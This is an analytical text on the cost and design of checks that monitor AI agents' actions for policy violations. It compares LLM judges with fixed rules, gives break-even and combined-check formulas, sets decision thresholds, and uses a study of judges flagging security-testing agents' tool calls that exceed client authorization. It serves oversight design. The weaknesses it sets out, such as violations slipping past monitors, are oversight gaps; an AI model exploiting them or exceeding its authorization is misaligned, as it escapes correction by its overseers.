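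Language models have made specifications much cheaper to draft. SpecAgent, which uses a model to write them, cost about $0.62 in model calls, apparently an average over its test programs. The tool in *Specula* (2026) wrote specifications for 48 software systems and ran a model checker on them, at a cost of $19 to $168 per system, with a median of $57. Failed attempts add to the cost. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three older models each wrote specifications for 303 functions from three kinds of input, at $171 to $233 per model. Only 31.4% of the results passed the verifier, so each success cost about 74 cents.

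Those specifications describe programs rather than an agent's policy. *AutoCedar* (2026) is closer, because it uses a model to write access rules in the policy language Cedar and a solver to check them against a formal target. The model calls cost an average of 2 to 4 cents per policy, but the researchers supplied the target in those tests. For a new document, a reviewer has to approve the system's reading of every condition, and the figure excludes the reviewer's time. No published study seems to give the full cost of formally specifying an agent's policy, including experts' hours.

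### A break-even example

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's actions are violations, a false alarm costs $0.10, and a miss costs $50. All numbers in this example are invented. Without a verifier, violations cost an average of $0.25 per action.

An LLM judge costs $0.002 per check, has a false alarm rate of 0.4% and misses 15% of violations:

*0.002 + 0.995 × 0.004 × 0.10 + 0.005 × 0.15 × 50 ≈ $0.040 per action*

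A set of rules costs $2,000 to write and practically nothing to run. It has a false alarm rate of 2% and misses 2% of violations:

*2,000/N + 0.995 × 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.005 × 0.02 × 50 ≈ $0.007 + 2,000/N*

The rules save about $0.033 per action, so they pay off after about 61,000 actions. If they miss 30% of violations, they cost $0.077 plus $2,000/N per action, where N is the number of actions, and never pay off.

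| Change to the example | Judge, per action | Rules, per action after preparation | Actions until the rules pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.040 | $0.007 | 61,000 |
| Judge calls are free | $0.038 | $0.007 | 65,000 |
| Rules miss 10% | $0.040 | $0.027 | 155,000 |
| Rules miss 30% | $0.040 | $0.077 | never |
| A miss costs $5 | $0.006 | $0.002 | 547,000 |
| A false alarm costs $5 | $0.059 | $0.105 | never |

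Misses account for 94% of the judge's cost, while model calls make up only 5%. Each percentage point of miss rate adds a quarter of a cent per action, which is more than a check costs. The rules eventually pay off only if they miss less than about 15% of violations, and whether they do depends mainly on how many of the violations need judgment. AgentTrust's rules, for example, missed well under 15% on the scenarios used to develop them but far more on unfamiliar ones.

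The cost of a false alarm also matters, because these rules raise five times as many as the judge. If a false alarm costs more than about $2.20, the rules never pay off, even with a miss rate of 2%.

Upkeep can also determine which checker costs less for an agent that takes few actions. If the rules need $500 of review each month, the agent has to take about 15,000 actions a month for the savings to cover it. The example leaves out the cost of preparing the judge, although someone has to write and test its prompt. Only the difference between the two preparation costs affects the break-even point.

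The assumed price of a check, $0.002, is near the low end of published figures. The LLM verifier in *PolicyGuide* cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task for an average of 7.4 to 11.5 checks, or nearly $0.05 per check. For each check, it writes more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) to trace where the agent is in its workflow and what evidence it has. This output accounted for about 70% of the cost.

### Combining two checks

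Suppose a harness runs both a gate, with miss rate *m₁* and false alarm rate *a₁*, and a judge, with miss rate *m₂* and false alarm rate *a₂*. Their errors are independent if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, and likewise for false alarms.

If the harness blocks an action when either check objects, a violation gets through only when both miss it. A permissible action gets through only when neither objects:

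*miss rate = m₁·m₂*
*false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)*

If the harness blocks only when both object, the formulas swap:

*miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)*
*false alarm rate = a₁·a₂*

AgentTrust's hybrid blocks when either check objects, while the two stages of Claude Code's auto mode must both object.

In a third arrangement, the rules can leave an action unresolved, and only those actions go to the judge. If the rules wrongly clear a share *w* of violations and leave a share *u* unresolved, the miss rate is *w + u·m₂*. The last row of the table assumes rules that block 70% of violations, clear 1% and leave 29% to the judge. The same rules clear 80% of permissible actions, block 0.5% and leave 19.5% to the judge. The other rows use the judge from the example and the poor rules that miss 30%.

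| Arrangement | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Actions the judge checks | Cost per action after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 15% | 0.4% | 100% | $0.040 |
| Rules alone | 30% | 2% | 0% | $0.077 |
| Block if either objects | 4.5% | 2.4% | 98% | $0.016 |
| Block only if both object | 40.5% | 0.008% | 2% | $0.101 |
| Judge gets unresolved actions | 5.4% | 0.6% | 20% | $0.014 |

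The rules would never recover their cost if used alone, but they would after about 82,000 actions if the harness added them to the judge and blocked any action that either one flags. Blocking only the actions that both flag is a poor choice here, but it would make sense if false alarms were very expensive and misses cost little. The last row probably understates the cost of its arrangement, because the unresolved actions are likely to be harder to judge than average. If the judge missed 30% of the violations among them, the cost would rise to $0.025.

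Correlated errors reduce these benefits. If the two checks' misses have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both miss a violation is:

*m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))*

A correlation of 0.3 between the judge's errors and the rules' errors raises the miss rate from 4.5% to 9.4% when an objection from either one blocks an action, and the rules then need about 166,000 actions to pay off. At the highest possible correlation, the rules catch nothing that the judge misses. When both must object, a correlation of 0.3 raises the false-alarm rate from 0.008% to about 0.27%.

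Yang found that a judge overlaps less with rules than with another judge, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of check. Rhodes found a similar effect when four models voted on which policy conditions code could settle. When all four labeled a condition "decidable", they were correct 97% of the time on regulation, where they tended to err in different directions, and 83% of the time on a credit agent's rules, where they made the same mistakes.

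### Saving judge calls

Developers often run fixed rules before a judge to reduce model calls. How much this saves depends on whether the rules block or clear actions. Over a million actions, the example's judge costs $2,000 to run. Rules that blocked every violation would save 5,000 calls, or $10. Rules that cleared 80% of actions as safe would save $1,600, and the agent would wait for the judge on only the remaining 20%.

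But the judge never checks the violations that the rules wrongly clear. It would have caught 85% of them, so each one adds an expected $42.50 of harm. Clearing 80% of actions early saves about $1,900 through fewer judge checks and fewer false alarms. That saving disappears if the rules wrongly clear about 45 of the 5,000 violations, or 0.9%. If each judge check cost 5 cents instead, the rules could wrongly clear 19% of violations before the saving disappeared.

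Rhodes describes this trade-off with a cost model. Assigning a share *q* of *N* checks to code saves *N·q·c* in model calls but adds a cost of *N·q·f* times the expected loss from a wrongly assigned check, where *f* is the share of those checks that needed judgment. Rhodes concludes that the savings outweigh the cost of setup at any realistic volume, and assumes that testing each rule brings *f* close to zero. But Rhodes's own COVER procedure left *f* well above zero, and its errors could easily cost more than the model calls it saves when misses are expensive.

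### Choosing an operating point

Some judges estimate the probability *q* that an action is a violation. Blocking the action then costs *(1 − q)·A* on average and allowing it costs *q·M*, so blocking is cheaper when:

*q > A / (A + M)*

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this threshold for security alerts. The threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 2% of the actions given a 2% probability of being violations are violations. *Removable Defects* (2026) adds that operators must be able to move the threshold when the stakes change.

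In the example, the threshold is 0.10/50.10, or 0.2%, which is suspiciously low. The average action has a 0.5% chance of being a violation, so a judge with no other information about an action would have to block it. By the formula, blocking everything costs about 10 cents per action and allowing everything costs 25 cents. The formula is wrong to charge 10 cents for every false alarm, however many there are. That charge may be right for an occasional retry, but it is too low when every action is blocked, because the agent then can't finish any work.

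Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, got a similar result with 125 labeled actions, most of them hard cases. With a penalty of 50 for running a dangerous action and 1 for sending a safe action to a person, the policy with the lowest penalty sent almost everything for review. Turan then simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and loses two percentage points of reliability with each one after that. Sending 64% of actions for review let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, but the simulation illustrates how false alarms can tire a reviewer into missing dangerous actions.

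Because these costs are uncertain, an operator may prefer to limit one type of error and minimize the other. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), for example, looks for the highest recall that keeps false alarms within a set limit. It also warns that the false-alarm rate can be within the limit overall but much higher in one kind of work, so an operator may need a separate limit for each kind.

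Data from *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) can show how such a choice works. The study tested eight models as judges of 4,897 tool calls by agents doing security testing. A call was a violation if it went beyond what the client authorized. Five professional testers labeled every call, and 7.7% were violations. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

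| Judge and its input | Price per 1,000 calls (June 2026) | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, user's request and earlier calls | $3.22 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, user's request only | $4.20 | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, user's request only | $1.84 | 9.3% | 19.1% |

Caldwell and colleagues recommend the GLM setting when cost matters most and the Opus setting when a miss would be very serious. Switching from GLM to Opus adds about nine false alarms for each miss it prevents, so it makes sense if a miss does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio depends on how common violations are. If only 0.5% of calls were violations and the error rates stayed the same, Opus would add about 150 false alarms for each miss it prevented.

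If the miss rate can be at most 10%, GLM doesn't qualify. Haiku appears to qualify, but the test had only about 380 violations, and the 95% confidence interval for Haiku's miss rate reaches almost 13%. The interval for Opus ends just below 9%. Calls from the same run aren't independent, so the true intervals are probably wider. An operator who needs to be confident of meeting the limit should compare it with the top of each interval, which leaves only Opus.

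More context can lead to more misses. With the full record of the agent's work, Opus cost $17.64 per 1,000 calls and missed 15.9% of violations, nearly three times as many as with the user's request alone, but it raised fewer false alarms, about 8%.

A limit on delay restricts how many actions can go to the judge. If a judge takes 1.5 seconds and the average delay must not exceed 0.3 seconds, at most 20% of actions can go to it. The arrangement that sends only unresolved actions would just meet this limit, but each of those actions would still take 1.5 seconds. If 99% of all actions must finish their check within half a second, the judge can review at most 1% of them, and the operator needs a faster judge or rules that settle nearly all actions.

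### When model prices fall

In the break-even example, cheaper model calls reduce the judge's total cost only slightly. Even if the calls were free, the judge's misses would cost 3.8 cents per action, and the rules would pay off after 65,000 actions instead of 61,000. Lower prices help more if the operator spends the savings on a better judge. Halving the miss rate from 15% to 7.5% would save almost 1.9 cents per action, enough to justify paying about ten times as much per check.

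A higher price doesn't guarantee a better judge. In Caldwell and colleagues' test, the open model GLM-5.2 had the highest F1 score, 0.66, and cost about a third as much as the best Claude setting, which scored 0.60.

Falling prices also weaken the case for letting rules clear actions before the model checks them. If a model check cost $0.0002, a tenth of the price in the example, rules that cleared 80% of actions would be worth using only if they wrongly cleared fewer than about 0.2% of violations. Drafting rules with a model would get cheaper too, but it costs only $1.02 for an airline's policy, so the saving would be small. Most of the remaining preparation cost is the time people spend checking the rules, which doesn't fall with the price of model calls.
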